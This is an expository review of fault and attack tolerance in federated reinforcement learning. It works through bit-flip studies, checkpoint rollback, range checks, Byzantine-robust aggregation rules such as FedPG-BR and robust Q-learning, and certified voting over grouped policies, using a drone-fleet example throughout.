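All these rates are very high compared with those of conventional computing systems, which allow less than one wrong bit in 10¹⁵. Wan and colleagues justify rates above 1 per cent by citing measurements of memory chips that run at reduced voltage and of weak wireless links. They had small, battery-powered hardware in mind, and they describe the server as a designated agent, so it could be one of the drones. A server in a data centre would rarely have error rates this high.

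Flips from 0 to 1 did more damage than flips from 1 to 0. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so most of their bits are 0, and turning a high-order bit into a 1 makes a tiny weight very large. The number format limits the size of this error. With four bits for the whole-number part, the highest of those bits adds 8, and with ten it adds 512. An error of 512 in one drone's weight still shifts the shared weight by 128 after a plain mean over four drones. In tests on the finished drone policy, the format with ten whole-number bits was the most fragile of three, and the one with four was the most robust. Choosing a format that just covers the range of the weights therefore adds little overhead and helps protect against faults that averaging can't reduce enough.

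Wan and colleagues also tested doubling and tripling the communication interval after episode 2,000. Tripling it reduced total communication by 23.3 per cent. A longer interval reduced the harm from server faults but increased the harm from agent faults. They attribute the first effect to the server having fewer chances to send out bad data, and the second to faulty drones waiting longer for a good policy from the server. A fleet with fault-prone drones and a reliable server should therefore exchange often, and one with an unreliable server should exchange less often. However, a long interval delays repairs, because a corrected policy reaches the drones only at the next exchange.

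### Federation compared with a single agent

In the same experiments, federated agents with a faulty server did better than a single agent with faults of its own. In the worst maze case, the federated agents succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts and the single agent in 40 per cent. At about half that error rate, the figures were 98 and 71 per cent. Early faults did almost no harm in either case, so the federated agents' advantage near the end came from tolerating faults better, not from a higher starting level.

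Wan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training. A fault can push an agent into a situation it would normally never reach. An agent trained in one maze may not have learned how to act there, but a policy trained across 12 mazes has probably been trained on something similar. They also measured how clearly each policy separated good actions from bad ones, using the standard deviation of the actions' values. It was 0.255 for a single agent and 0.405, 0.472 and 0.504 for federations of 4, 8 and 12 agents. When the gap between actions is larger, a fault has to change the values more before a bad action has the highest value.

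Among fleets of two, four and six drones, the larger ones also flew further under both kinds of fault. Extra drones can't dilute an error that arises in the server, so Wan and colleagues again attribute the improvement under server faults to the better policy that a larger fleet learns.

The federated drones had only a small advantage over a single drone. In the worst case, the result was 582 metres against 571, a difference of 2 per cent, and the slides give no error ranges. The federation was ahead in all twelve combinations of error rate and timing, by 1 to 23 metres, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. But an advantage this small is a weak basis for choosing one design over the other.

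The comparison helps to decide whether a single agent should join a federation. The operator of a fleet would instead compare a federation of 12 with 12 separate agents, where a single fault would hit only one of them. If that agent's success rate fell to 40 per cent and the other 11 stayed at 98, the fleet's average would be 93 per cent. One server fault of the same severity reduced the federation's average to 57 per cent. Federation made a fault less harmful to each agent it reached, but the server passed the fault on to all of them. The counter-result therefore shows a benefit of shared training but does not refute the claim that the server is a weak point.

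### Returning to an earlier policy

To limit the damage from faults during training, Wan and colleagues have the server save a checkpoint of the weights at every fifth exchange with the agents. They assume a fault has occurred if an agent's reward falls by more than 25 per cent and stays down for a set number of episodes (50 in the maze, 200 for the drones). If only one agent's reward has dropped, they attribute the fault to that agent and give it a copy of the checkpoint. If the rewards of more than half the agents have dropped, they attribute it to the server, which returns to the checkpoint and resumes training.

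If the rewards recover within the same number of episodes, the fault counts as transient and resolved. With this scheme, the success rate in the maze stayed above 96 per cent under faults, and the drones flew more than 712 metres. The agents keep running while the server checks its memory, so the drones don't have to land for the repair.

The delay in detecting a fault could leave the server without a clean checkpoint, a problem that Wan and colleagues don't discuss. If the maze agents communicate after every episode, the server saves ten new checkpoints during the 50 episodes it takes to detect a fault. All ten could contain the corrupted weights. To be sure of having a clean copy, the server would have to keep the last eleven checkpoints, or stop saving as soon as rewards begin to fall. For drones, where detection takes 200 episodes, it would have to keep 41. Storing that many is practical,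 but the server also has to choose the right copy, and restoring an older one discards more learning.

The majority rule is least reliable when the drones most need to learn something new. Suppose a storm covers the whole city and all five drones earn far lower rewards for 50 flights. Nothing is wrong with the server, but more than half the rewards have dropped, so it returns to a policy from before the storm, and the drones lose what they have learned about flying in strong wind. If the storm passes, rewards recover and the operator wrongly concludes that restoring the checkpoint fixed a fault. If the storm continues, rewards stay low, and a server that applied the rule again would also discard what the drones learn next.

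The rule can also miss a real server fault. If the corrupted weights matter only in the crosswinds at the harbour, only the harbour drone's reward drops. The rule then attributes the fault to that drone, and the server sends it a checkpoint that may have the same corruption. The rule as described does not cover cases where rewards drop for between two and six of 12 agents. A fault that lowers rewards by 20 per cent never triggers the rule.

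An operator could test whether the storm or a fault is causing the poor performance by flying the saved policy and the current one in the same weather. If both do badly, the weather is the likely cause. If the saved policy does clearly better, the current weights are probably corrupt. The test needs enough flights to distinguish the two causes, and those flights carry some risk, but it doesn't erase anything in the meantime.

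A second computer can check for faults in the averaging even more directly by recalculating the mean and comparing the results, since a given set of uploads has only one correct mean. For five drones, each with a network of 41,000 parameters like the one in the remote-controlled cars, this means adding up about 205,000 numbers. Wan and colleagues watched rewards instead of comparing bits because many flipped bits do no harm, so a comparison would raise unnecessary alarms. On a server, an unnecessary alarm only requires repeating the calculation. The comparison wouldn't detect an upload that was already wrong when it arrived, including one that an agent had corrupted deliberately.

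### Checking weights during use

After training, the agents use the policy without changing it, and a flipped bit in a drone's memory affects every later decision until something corrects it. In the maze, a flip that affected only one step did almost no harm, because the next actions could make up for one wrong move.

Wan and colleagues use a range check for the lasting errors. Before the agents use the finished policy, the software records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and widens both limits by 10 per cent. If the weights in a layer run from −0.8 to 1.0, for example, the accepted range is −0.88 to 1.1. The network skips any calculation that uses a weight outside this range, as though the weight were zero. The check detects a weight that changes from 0.2 to 8.2, but misses one that changes from 0.2 to 0.7 because the new value is still within the range.

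With the check, the maze agents succeeded up to 3.3 times as often as they did without protection, and the drones flew up to 1.4 times as far. Both gains were measured under faults, so they don't mean that the protected agents did better than agents with healthy hardware. Since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, the unprotected maze agents succeeded in at most about 30 per cent of attempts in the case with the 3.3-fold gain.

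A similar check could protect agents during training. Each drone could compare a new broadcast with the previous one and reject it if any weight had changed too much. This would easily catch an error of 6 from the server but might miss one that averaging had already reduced to 0.5, so it would work best against errors that averaging can't reduce. But the limits would have to allow for the weight changes that normal learning causes, and FRL-FI tested range checks only on finished policies.

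Wan and colleagues report that their protection adds less than 2.7 per cent runtime overhead. They compared it with triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of the hardware do the same calculation and take a majority vote. The extra hardware adds weight and uses power, so the drone has to fly more slowly. Using a performance model rather than flight tests, they estimated that triple redundancy would make the safe flight distance 9.3 per cent shorter than with their own scheme on a larger drone, and 87.8 per cent shorter on the small DJI Spark.

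Triple hardware adds weight, which is a strong argument against it for drones but a much weaker one for a server on the ground. Because a server fault reaches every agent, adding two computers there could protect the whole fleet without making any drone heavier. The three computers would need separate power supplies and separate copies of the data, because if they all read the same corrupted file, they would all produce the same wrong result.

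### What later fault studies changed

*ReaLM* (2025), a later study of language models, injects errors into calculations rather than memory, because error-correcting codes can deal with memory errors effectively. These codes store extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit. FRL-FI puts its faults in memory because the codes use too much power and space on small devices. FRL-FI's results therefore apply best when the server is also a small device. In a server with protected memory, silent corruption is more likely to come from a wrong calculation, and repeating the calculation on other hardware could detect the error.

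Encryption can make a server less tolerant of faults. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examines fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't read. In a test with an encrypted network for classifying cancer data, a single flipped bit could make the decrypted result wrong, and the server had no way to detect the error. The test used a trained network and did not average updates, but a server that adds up encrypted updates would do similar arithmetic. That server also couldn't check the range of the weights, so the agents would have to check it after decryption.

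Server faults and agent faults may not be independent. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) reports that an attacker can cause memory errors in a server through its agents.

Two further studies of drones save energy by lowering the chip's voltage, and accept some bit errors because this makes its memory less reliable. *BERRY* (2023) trains a single drone's policy with bit errors present, so that it learns to work despite them. With a chip at 77 per cent of its normal minimum voltage, the simulated drone completed about 85 per cent of its flights. The method also worked at error rates above and below those in training.

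*MulBERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2024) extended this to simulated fleets of 4, 8 and 12 drones with a server. Each drone updates its policy using gradients from both the clean weights and a copy with flipped bits. The method also adjusts the communication interval and the averaging weights during training. In the best setting, flight energy fell by 19 per cent, from 75.8 to 61.4 joules, and completed missions rose by 22 per cent. The processor uses only about 5 per cent of a drone's power, so most of the saving is indirect, because a cooler chip needs a smaller heat sink and a lighter drone uses less energy to fly.

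Averaging can dilute errors from some agents, but only if enough of the others send correct updates. In *MulBERRY*, the shared policy failed to converge when all the drones in a fleet of four trained at low voltage at the same time. When they took turns at normal voltage, the policy converged and the chips stayed cool enough. The bit errors in *MulBERRY* arise in the drones, so it adds evidence about agent faults but not server faults. FRL-FI's comparison of the two remains untested on any other system.

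## Filtering out faulty or hostile agents

The server can check its averaging by repeating it on a second computer, but this doesn't show whether the uploads were right. One of the five delivery drones may have a cracked wind sensor, or a rival firm may have tampered with its software. Either way, its upload is a list of numbers that looks like any other.

Much of the work on this problem assumes that some agents may be Byzantine, meaning that they can send anything, whether they are broken or hostile. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

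*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a single adversary controls all the Byzantine agents. The adversary knows the algorithm, every agent's data and every message, but can't change or delay honest agents' messages. An agent that sends nothing, or sends a message in the wrong format, counts as Byzantine. The set of Byzantine agents can change each round, so an agent that was honest in earlier rounds may not be honest now.

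A guarantee against this adversary also covers ordinary breakdowns, because the adversary could have sent any numbers that a flipped bit or a broken sensor produces. The server therefore doesn't have to diagnose a fault before protecting itself against it. But this fault model doesn't cover faults in the server, and it helps only if the Byzantine agents are a minority.

### What one update can do to an average

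Suppose each drone's update is a single number. Four honest drones send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, and a faulty one sends −2.5. The mean of the honest numbers is 1.075, but the mean of all five is 0.36. A hostile drone that knew the other four numbers could set the mean to any value m by sending 5m − 4.3, such as −54.3 for a mean of −10. In a larger fleet, it could do the same by sending a number further from zero.

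The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter's middle value instead of its mean. Here it is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the faulty drone sent −2,500. The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With b = 1, it drops −2.5 and 1.3, and the mean of the other three is also 1.0. If at most b agents are faulty, any faulty value that remains after trimming has at least one honest value above it and one below it, so it can't pull the result outside the range of the honest values.

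Both rules also discard useful information from healthy agents. Suppose three healthy drones have each learned something different and send the updates (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The mean is (1, 1, 1), but the median is (0, 0, 0), so the round leaves the shared policy unchanged. Even when all the drones are learning the same thing, the median is noisier than the mean. With many agents and normally distributed errors, its variance is about 57 per cent higher.

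Jordan and colleagues use a general definition of a robust rule. The result AR of the aggregation must satisfy

E‖AR − ḡ‖² ≤ C · α · D,

where ḡ is the mean of the honest updates, α is the fraction of Byzantine agents, D is the average squared distance between two honest updates and C is a constant. The damage that Byzantine agents can do therefore depends on how much the honest agents disagree. If the honest updates lie close together, a faulty update has to lie close to them as well to have any influence.

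### Why reinforcement learning is harder to protect

Most robust rules come from supervised learning, and *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains why they don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. One reason is that policy gradients are very noisy. If chance differences in the wind spread the honest drones' updates between −2 and 4, a hostile drone can send −2 in every round without standing out. The variance attack, developed by Baruch and colleagues, exploits this kind of noise. The attackers estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates, then all send a value shifted as far from the mean as the normal spread allows. One round does little harm, but the harm accumulates because the attackers shift the value in the same direction every time.

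The data also shift with the policy, so flights recorded under an old policy give a biased gradient for a new one. A bad update that gets past the filter also changes where the honest drones fly next, as with the riverside route. The return usually has many peaks as a function of θ, so the theory guarantees only a stationary point, not the best policy.

### The two filters of FedPG-BR

Fan and colleagues call their method FedPG-BR (federated policy gradient with Byzantine resilience). In each round, every honest agent sends the server the gradient from B trajectories. The server compares whole updates by the distance between them, rather than parameter by parameter.

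For each of the five updates above, the server counts how many of the five lie within a threshold of 0.5, including the update itself. An update becomes a candidate if its count is more than half the number of drones. The four honest updates each have a count of four, and −2.5 has a count of one. The mean of the four candidates is 1.075, and the server picks 1.1, the candidate closest to that mean, as the central update. It then averages every update within 0.5 of 1.1. All four honest updates are kept, so the result is 1.075, the same as if the faulty drone had not taken part.

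The method has two thresholds, and both depend on σ, the furthest that the gradient from any single trajectory can lie from the true gradient. The narrow one is

2σ√(V/B), with V = 2 log(2K/δ),

where K is the number of agents and δ is the accepted chance that some honest pair lies further apart than this. Averaging over more trajectories pulls the honest updates together, so the threshold shrinks as B grows. The wide threshold is simply 2σ, because two updates that each lie within σ of the true gradient can't be more than 2σ apart. The server tries the narrow filter first. If fewer than (1 − α)K updates survive, it starts again with the wide one. With the settings of one of the experiments (σ = 0.9, ten agents, about 48 trajectories each and δ = 0.6), the thresholds are about 0.69 and 1.8.

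The wide filter can remove an honest update, although Fan and colleagues claim it never does. For example, if σ = 1 and the true gradient is 0, the honest updates could be 1, 1, 1 and −1 and the faulty ones 3, 3 and 4/3. All seven qualify as candidates. Their mean is 4/3, so the faulty 4/3 becomes the central update, and the honest −1 is removed because it is 2.33 away. Keeping everything within 4σ of the central update would retain every honest update, because a candidate is always within 2σ of an honest update and therefore within 3σ of the true gradient. However, faulty updates as far as 7σ from the true gradient could then get through, compared with the 3σ limit that Fan and colleagues give.

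After filtering, the server takes several small steps instead of one large one. Before each step, it runs b trajectories of its own with its current policy and computes two gradients from them, one for the current parameters and one for the parameters it broadcast. It then moves in the direction

filtered average + (current gradient − old gradient).

If the filtered average is 1.075 and the server's own trajectories give a gradient of 1.4 for the current policy and 1.5 for the old one, the step uses 1.075 + 1.4 − 1.5 = 0.975. As in Fed-DVR-Q, using the same trajectories for both gradients cancels much of the noise. Because the trajectories come from the current policy, the server computes the old gradient by weighting each trajectory by its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the current one.

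The server takes a random number of steps, B/b on average, so it collects about as many trajectories per round as one agent. Faulty agents cannot influence the server's own trajectories, but any error they cause in the filtered average affects every step until the next round.

### What more agents can and cannot buy

Fan and colleagues prove that after T rounds the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

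G/(T·B^(1/3)) + σ²/(K·B) + α²σ²V/B,

where G is the return the policy could still gain at the start. The middle term is ordinary noise and has the number of agents in its denominator. The last term comes from faulty updates that pass the filter. To bring the total down to ε, each agent needs a batch of about 1/(εK) trajectories to control the noise and about α²/ε to control the faulty updates. The number of rounds is about 1/(ε·B^(1/3)). Multiplying rounds by batch size gives the number of trajectories each agent has to run:

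O(1/(ε^(5/3) K^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)).

Adding agents reduces only the noise part. Suppose three agents in ten are faulty (α = 0.3), and ignore constants. With ten agents, the noise part is 22 per cent of the trajectories a lone honest agent needs and the faulty part is 20 per cent, so each agent has to run about 42 per cent as many trajectories as it would alone. With a hundred agents the figure is 25 per cent, and adding more can't bring it below 20 per cent.

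The constants make the bound less encouraging. The theorem multiplies the noise term by 8 and the faulty term by 96, and V is about 7 with ten agents and δ = 0.6. At α = 0.3 the faulty term is then about 76 times the noise term, so adding a tenth agent lowers the bound by almost nothing. The bound is an upper limit on the error, and the experiments suggest it is very loose.

Fan and colleagues call the faulty part unavoidable. The later analysis by Jordan and colleagues gives a different picture. Their server-based method, ByzPG, needs

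O(√α/(√K·ε³) + 1/(K·ε³))

trajectories per agent, where ε now stands for the length of the gradient instead of its square. Here the faulty part does shrink as agents join, though more slowly than the noise part. At α = 0.3, going from ten agents to a hundred reduces the total by about three quarters, compared with about two fifths in the bound for FedPG-BR. The shrinking can't go on forever, because the theorem caps the step size and a very large fleet reaches the cap.

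### Ten agents, three of them Byzantine

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on three simulated tasks: CartPole, LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft) and HalfCheetah (making a two-legged robot run). Three of the ten agents were Byzantine. In one test, these agents sent random vectors. In another, they ignored the shared policy and acted at random, as a robot with broken hardware might, then sent gradients computed from those trajectories. In the last, they computed the correct gradient, reversed it and multiplied it by 2.5.

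For comparison, Fan and colleagues ran two other policy gradient methods, GPOMDP and SVRPG, with a plain mean at the server. In HalfCheetah, both did worse with ten agents, three of them Byzantine, than with a single honest agent. When the Byzantine agents acted at random, neither method learned in any of the tasks. Reversed gradients also stopped them from learning in CartPole and LunarLander, because a few large reversed gradients can cancel out the honest ones. If seven agents send g and three send −2.5g, the mean is −0.05g.

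FedPG-BR with three Byzantine agents clearly beat a single agent in every test and did about as well as ten honest agents. It also did well against the variance attack. Fan and colleagues then designed an attack by agents that know how the filter works. The three attackers use their own trajectories to estimate the true gradient and σ, and all send a vector shifted by 3σ, the largest shift they expect to pass the filter. Performance fell only slightly. As described, however, the attackers don't aim the shift against the gradient, so attackers with the same knowledge could probably do more harm. Later attacks get past filters of this kind and led to the voting schemes in the next section.

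The effects are large and the results are averages over ten runs, so the benefit over a plain mean is convincing. But the experiments don't include a median or a trimmed mean, so they give no reason to prefer these filters to simpler methods. They also don't test the theorem closely. With ten agents and 48 trajectories each, the theorem requires δ to be at most about 0.0004. The experiments used 0.6, which makes the narrow filter much stricter than the proof allows.

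### A minority, and a known amount of noise

The filter works only if more than half the agents are honest. If three of the five drones send −2.5, those three become the candidates, −2.5 becomes the central update, and the server discards the two honest drones.

An honest majority is a safe assumption if faults are independent. If each of five drones has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty in a given round, three or more are faulty at once in less than 1 per cent of rounds. But if three of them carry wind sensors from the same defective batch, that one defect can make a majority faulty. *MulBERRY* had a similar problem when all four drones trained at low voltage together. An attacker who can easily enrol new agents can also create a hostile majority, unless someone checks who is joining.

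The server also has to be given α, and the experiments used the true value. Suppose α is set to 0.2 when three agents in ten are faulty. Unless a faulty update gets through, the narrow filter keeps at most seven updates, fewer than the eight required. The server therefore falls back on the wide filter in nearly every round and accepts faulty updates that the narrow filter would have rejected.

The bound on noise is harder to justify because it applies to every possible trajectory, including the worst. Suppose an ordinary flight contributes 1 to a drone's gradient, and a flight that ends in a crash contributes −40. One crash in forty flights brings the drone's update down to about 0. If the other drones' updates are close to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the server discards the only update that contains information about what causes a crash.

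To satisfy the assumption, σ would have to be about 41. Even the narrow threshold would then be above 40 for a fleet of five (with δ = 0.05), so the faulty −2.5 would pass easily. Jordan and colleagues assume only that the variance is bounded, which suits rare events better. If one flight in 200 ends in a crash, the standard deviation is about 2.9. Their weaker assumption extends the proof to more cases, but it doesn't make individual updates less noisy, so a robust rule may still discount the unusual update from a drone that has just crashed.

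### Unusual or faulty?

Both FedPG-BR and ByzPG assume that all agents practise in copies of the same environment. Under that assumption, only chance or a fault can make an update differ from the others. The five drones fly in different districts, so a drone's update can also differ because of where it flies.

Suppose the three inland drones send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, where a larger number means flying wider around towers. The harbour drone, which meets violent gusts, sends 3.0, and the faulty drone sends −2.5. A narrow threshold of 0.5 keeps only the three inland updates. That is one short of the expected four, so the server applies the wide filter. Its threshold of 1.0 still excludes the harbour update, so the result is 1.0 instead of 1.5, the mean of the four honest updates. The wide filter would have kept a harbour update of 1.7, so it allows for a slightly unusual district but entirely excludes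 a very unusual one.

Bad luck varies from round to round, but the harbour is always windy, so the server removes the drone's update every time and the drone keeps receiving a policy trained for calmer air. The other agents would also need the drone's experience if their own conditions became windier. FedDIA gives extra weight to agents in hard environments, and the method of Luo and colleagues does the same for agents that are furthest over their safety limits. A distance filter applied before either rule could remove the agents that the rule is meant to help.

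Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the narrow threshold shrinks as B grows while the difference between districts stays the same. With the HalfCheetah settings, going from 48 to 480 trajectories per agent lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.22. An honest agent whose true gradient differs from the others' by 0.4 would usually pass at first and usually fail later. The wide filter may not help, because in a fleet of ten where the server allows for three faulty agents, it is used only if fewer than seven updates pass the narrow one. The server can therefore drop three healthy but unusual agents in every round without any sign that something is wrong.

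A filter that uses only the updates cannot tell a hostile drone from an honest one at the harbour, because both can send exactly the same updates. The operator therefore needs other evidence. The server could record which agents it excludes and how often, although the model of Fan and colleagues rules out keeping such a history. An engineer could then inspect the harbour drone's sensors, or fly a trusted drone there and compare the updates. If conditions at the harbour really are different, the drone probably needs its own policy or an extra input, such as readings from a wind gauge.

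### A server with its own environment

Both methods also need an honest server that can collect its own trajectories. At each step of ByzPG, the server either collects gradients from all the agents, using a large batch of N trajectories, and combines them with a robust rule, or updates the policy from a small batch of its own. The choice is random, and Jordan and colleagues set the probability of a large-batch step to 1/N. With a batch of 50, the server would therefore consult the agents in about one step out of 50. In their analysis, the bias from filtering in the small-batch steps outweighs the benefit of having more agents.

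In a simulation, the server can run another copy of the task. A drone operator could use a simulator or a drone of its own, but would have to decide which district that simulator or drone should represent. If the server's copy has no gusts, its corrections push the policy towards calm-weather flying, and no filter checks the server. A hospital federation has a more basic difficulty, since its server has no patients on whom to try treatments.

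The server has to read each update separately to measure distances, which conflicts with the cryptographic methods for hiding individual updates (covered in a later section). Jordan and colleagues also have a version that works without a trusted server (covered in the section on decentralised designs).

### Robust Q-learning

*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies robust aggregation to tabular Q-learning. The server broadcasts its table at the start of each round, and the agents keep it fixed while they collect data. After each step, an agent computes the usual Q-learning target, and at the end of the round it sends the server its average target for each entry. If a drone turned at the bridge twenty times, the average it sends for that entry has a twentieth of the variance of a single target. For each entry, the server combines the agents' averages with a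 version of the trimmed mean and moves its table part of the way towards the result.

The agents make no local updates, so their tables can't diverge, which would make a faulty agent harder to detect. They also follow fixed rules for choosing actions during training, so a corrupted table can't change which data the honest agents collect next. Fixed rules are possible because Q-learning can learn about the best policy from data that another policy collected. The disadvantage is that the drones don't fly any better during training as the table improves.

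With N agents that each take T samples, the largest error in the table is, with high probability, at most of order

1/√(λNT) + α/√(λT),

up to logarithmic factors and powers of 1/(1 − γ). λ is the smallest share of an agent's samples that goes to any one entry. The part caused by faulty agents doesn't shrink as agents join, but it does shrink as each agent collects more data. The two parts are equal when N = 1/α², which is about 11 agents for α = 0.3 and 10,000 for α = 0.01. FedPG-BR's bound has the same crossover point.

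Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound. For any method, there is a problem on which the error is at least of order α/((1 − γ)√T) with a probability of at least one quarter. The proof uses two environments with slightly different average rewards. The faulty agents send reports that make the data from both look the same, so the server can't tell them apart. The argument holds even if the server receives the raw rewards, so giving up privacy wouldn't help. When learning values, faulty agents therefore still cause some error however many honest ones join.

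The trimming rule needs a large fleet. The server splits the reports at random into two halves, uses one half to set a lower and an upper limit, moves any report in the other half that lies outside the limits to the nearest limit, and averages that half. The share of reports beyond each limit is

8α + 24 log(4/δ)/N,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure for one estimate. If this share exceeds one half, the lower limit lies above the upper one and the rule stops making sense. That happens whenever α is above 1/16, although the theorem covers any α below one half. Even with no faulty agents, the rule needs about 210 agents for a 5 per cent chance of failure on a single entry. Five drones could not use it.

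The simulations therefore have thousands of agents. In one with 2,000, two agents sending extreme values were enough to make a plain mean useless, while the robust method stayed stable with 20 faulty agents. Maity and Mitra also used four standard small tasks. In CliffWalking, where a walker has to avoid a cliff edge, with 0.25 per cent of the agents faulty, the error fell from about 0.26 with 1,600 agents to 0.13 with 4,800. In all four tasks, 4,800 agents with 1 per cent faulty had a lower error than 1,600 honest ones. Each agent in these tasks received one sample of every state and action per round, which is possible in a simulator but not for a drone in flight.

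The attacks in these four tasks used values of plus or minus a million, which are easy to recognise. Maity and Mitra also tried a subtler attack on the 2,000 agents, in which five of them sent the honest mean plus one standard deviation. This shifts the average by only 0.0025 standard deviations, about a ninth of the ordinary noise in a mean of 2,000 reports, so the test could hardly have shown any harm. Fan and colleagues' test was much harder because 30 per cent of the agents were faulty, though it used far fewer agents.

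For samples taken along a single trajectory, following the theory also means discarding most of the data. Each agent uses only one step in every τ, to make the samples nearly independent. In a test with six states, τ was 140 under the theory. With 8,400 steps per agent, the error was 4.98, compared with 0.02 when the agents used every step.

An extension lets each agent visit only part of the environment. For each entry, the server compares only the agents that can visit that state, and at most a fraction α of those may be faulty. This helps when an agent is unusual because it visits states that most others don't. If the five districts are parts of one city and the state includes the drone's location, drones that never go to the harbour don't affect the harbour entries, and the server compares a harbour drone's reports only with those of other harbour drones. This requires enough harbour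 drones, and the server has to know which drones really fly there. If only one does, the server can't check its reports against any others, so it must either accept them or learn nothing about the harbour.

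## Voting among several policies instead of trusting one

FedPG-BR and the median both produce a single shared policy, and a hostile minority of agents can still ruin it. Fang and colleagues simulated 30 agents, nine of them hostile, and designed an attack tailored to the server's aggregation rule. The attack cut the reward in CartPole from 500, the highest possible, to 101.4 with FedPG-BR, and the reward in LunarLander from 219.3 to −33.3 with the median. Of the five attacks they tried, only this one substantially damaged FedPG-BR in all three tasks.

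In these tests the attacker knew the aggregation rule and every agent's update. A rival firm that had tampered with nine drones would probably not see the updates from the other 21. But FedPG-BR's CartPole reward still fell to 242.6 when the attacker knew only the rule and its own agents' updates. These results are consistent with FedPG-BR's theorem, which allows some error from faulty updates in every round and guarantees only a stationary point, where the policy may be poor.

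An attacker can also corrupt the experience agents learn from, rather than the updates they send. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies attackers who falsify what a few agents observe during training. For example, someone might buy a device that belongs to the fleet and feed its sensors false signals. In simulated tasks from CartPole to HalfCheetah, a few such agents were enough to harm the shared policy. Fang and colleagues don't test this kind of attack because they consider it often impractical, whereas Ma and colleagues consider it easy to carry out. Ma and colleagues' view seems more realistic for drones that work outdoors in a city.

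### Separate groups, one vote

Fang and colleagues propose a defence that does not rely on a single shared policy. It adapts a method for classifiers from *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). Cao, Zhang and colleagues extended that method in *FLCert* (2022).

Suppose the server divides a fleet of 30 drones into K groups before training, say five groups of six. It assigns each drone to a group by applying a hash function, a fixed formula whose results look random, to the drone's ID, so a drone can't choose its group or change it later. Each group then trains its own policy separately through the usual rounds, with any aggregation rule. After the last round, every drone receives all five policies. At each step of a flight, it runs all five on its current state and takes the action with the most votes. If three policies choose left, one right and one straight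 on, the drone turns left.

The policies rarely propose exactly the same steering angle, so for continuous actions the drone takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five proposed actions. For a single number such as an angle, this is the ordinary median. If three policies steer at −20 degrees and two at +20, the median of −20 takes the drone past the pillar, whereas the mean of −4 would take it into the pillar.

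The defence works because a hostile agent can influence only its own group's policy. This holds only if each drone practises with its own group's policy. If the drones practised with the vote, one poisoned policy could change where every drone flies and therefore what every group learns. The vote therefore protects no drone during training, and a drone in a poisoned group flies with the poisoned policy until training ends.

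### How many hostile agents a vote can absorb

Let v(s,a) be the number of policies that choose action a in state s when all agents are honest. Let x be the winning action and y the runner-up, with ties going to whichever comes first in a fixed list. The first theorem guarantees that the drone still takes action x in state s if the number of hostile agents is at most

n′ = ⌊(v(s,x) − v(s,y) − 1{y<x}) / 2⌋,

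where 1{y<x} is 1 if y comes before x in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

A hostile agent can spoil at most one group. At worst, that group's policy switches its vote from x to y, so x loses one vote, y gains one, and the lead shrinks by two. This proof doesn't depend on how the agent misbehaves, so the guarantee covers false sensor readings and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

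With five groups, a unanimous vote is safe against two hostile agents, a vote of four to one is safe against one, and a vote of three to two has no guarantee. The certificate therefore differs from state to state, depending on how the groups vote.

The formula uses the votes from a training run without an attack, which the operator may never see. But a drone can also compute its own certificate in flight, using the policies it actually has. If x leads by more than 2n′ votes among those policies, then n′ hostile agents can't have changed the winner, because undoing their changes would still leave x ahead.

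The theorem compares a run with the attack to a run without it, and assumes that the groups without hostile agents end up with the same policy in both. Cao and colleagues ensure this for classifiers by fixing the seed of the random number generator. Wind can't be controlled this way, so for real drones the comparison has to be with an imaginary run in the same weather. Each policy also has to choose the same action every time it is in a given state, such as its most probable one. The theorem guarantees only that the attack doesn't change the action chosen by the vote, so if honest training would have produced a bad action, the vote still produces it.

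### The guarantee for continuous actions

With continuous actions, even a mild attack can move the result slightly, so the second theorem limits the size of the change. If Φ(s) is the combined action without the attack and Φ′(s) the combined action with it, and n′ is below K/2, then

‖Φ(s) − Φ′(s)‖ ≤ 2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′),

where w is the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack.

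Suppose five policies propose steering angles of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 13 degrees. The median is 10 and w is 3. With one hostile agent the bound is 8 degrees, and with two it is 18, which would allow the drone to steer anywhere from −8 to 28 degrees. But two hostile agents can move the angle by at most 3 degrees, because the median of five numbers always lies within the range of the three honest ones. The bound is loose even with no hostile agents, when it allows a change of 2w and the actual change is zero. It is more useful for actions with several components, where the geometric median can leave the range of the honest actions.

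The guarantee also depends on how closely the honest policies agree. A drone that sees only the actions after an attack can't measure w reliably, because one poisoned policy can make w look very large by proposing an extreme angle. Using the geometric median matters in practice. When Fang and colleagues combined the actions with a mean or a trimmed mean instead, some attacks succeeded again even though the groups used robust rules.

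### Nine attackers, five groups

With five groups, the certificate covers at most two hostile agents, and the experiments had nine. The defence still worked. With FedPG-BR inside each group, the CartPole reward was 500 under the attack that had reduced the single policy to 101.4. In InvertedPendulum, when the hostile agents acted at random, the trimmed mean scored 1,000 with groups and 152.7 without them. CartPole rewards stayed close to their no-attack level even when 12 of the 30 agents were hostile.

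The theorem can't explain these results. If the server splits the agents at random into five groups of six, all nine hostile agents land in two groups about once in 6,500 splits. In every other split, at least three of the five policies come from groups with a hostile agent, and those three could decide every vote. The measured robustness therefore depends on the aggregation rule inside each group. Groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable despite the vote, which confirms this.

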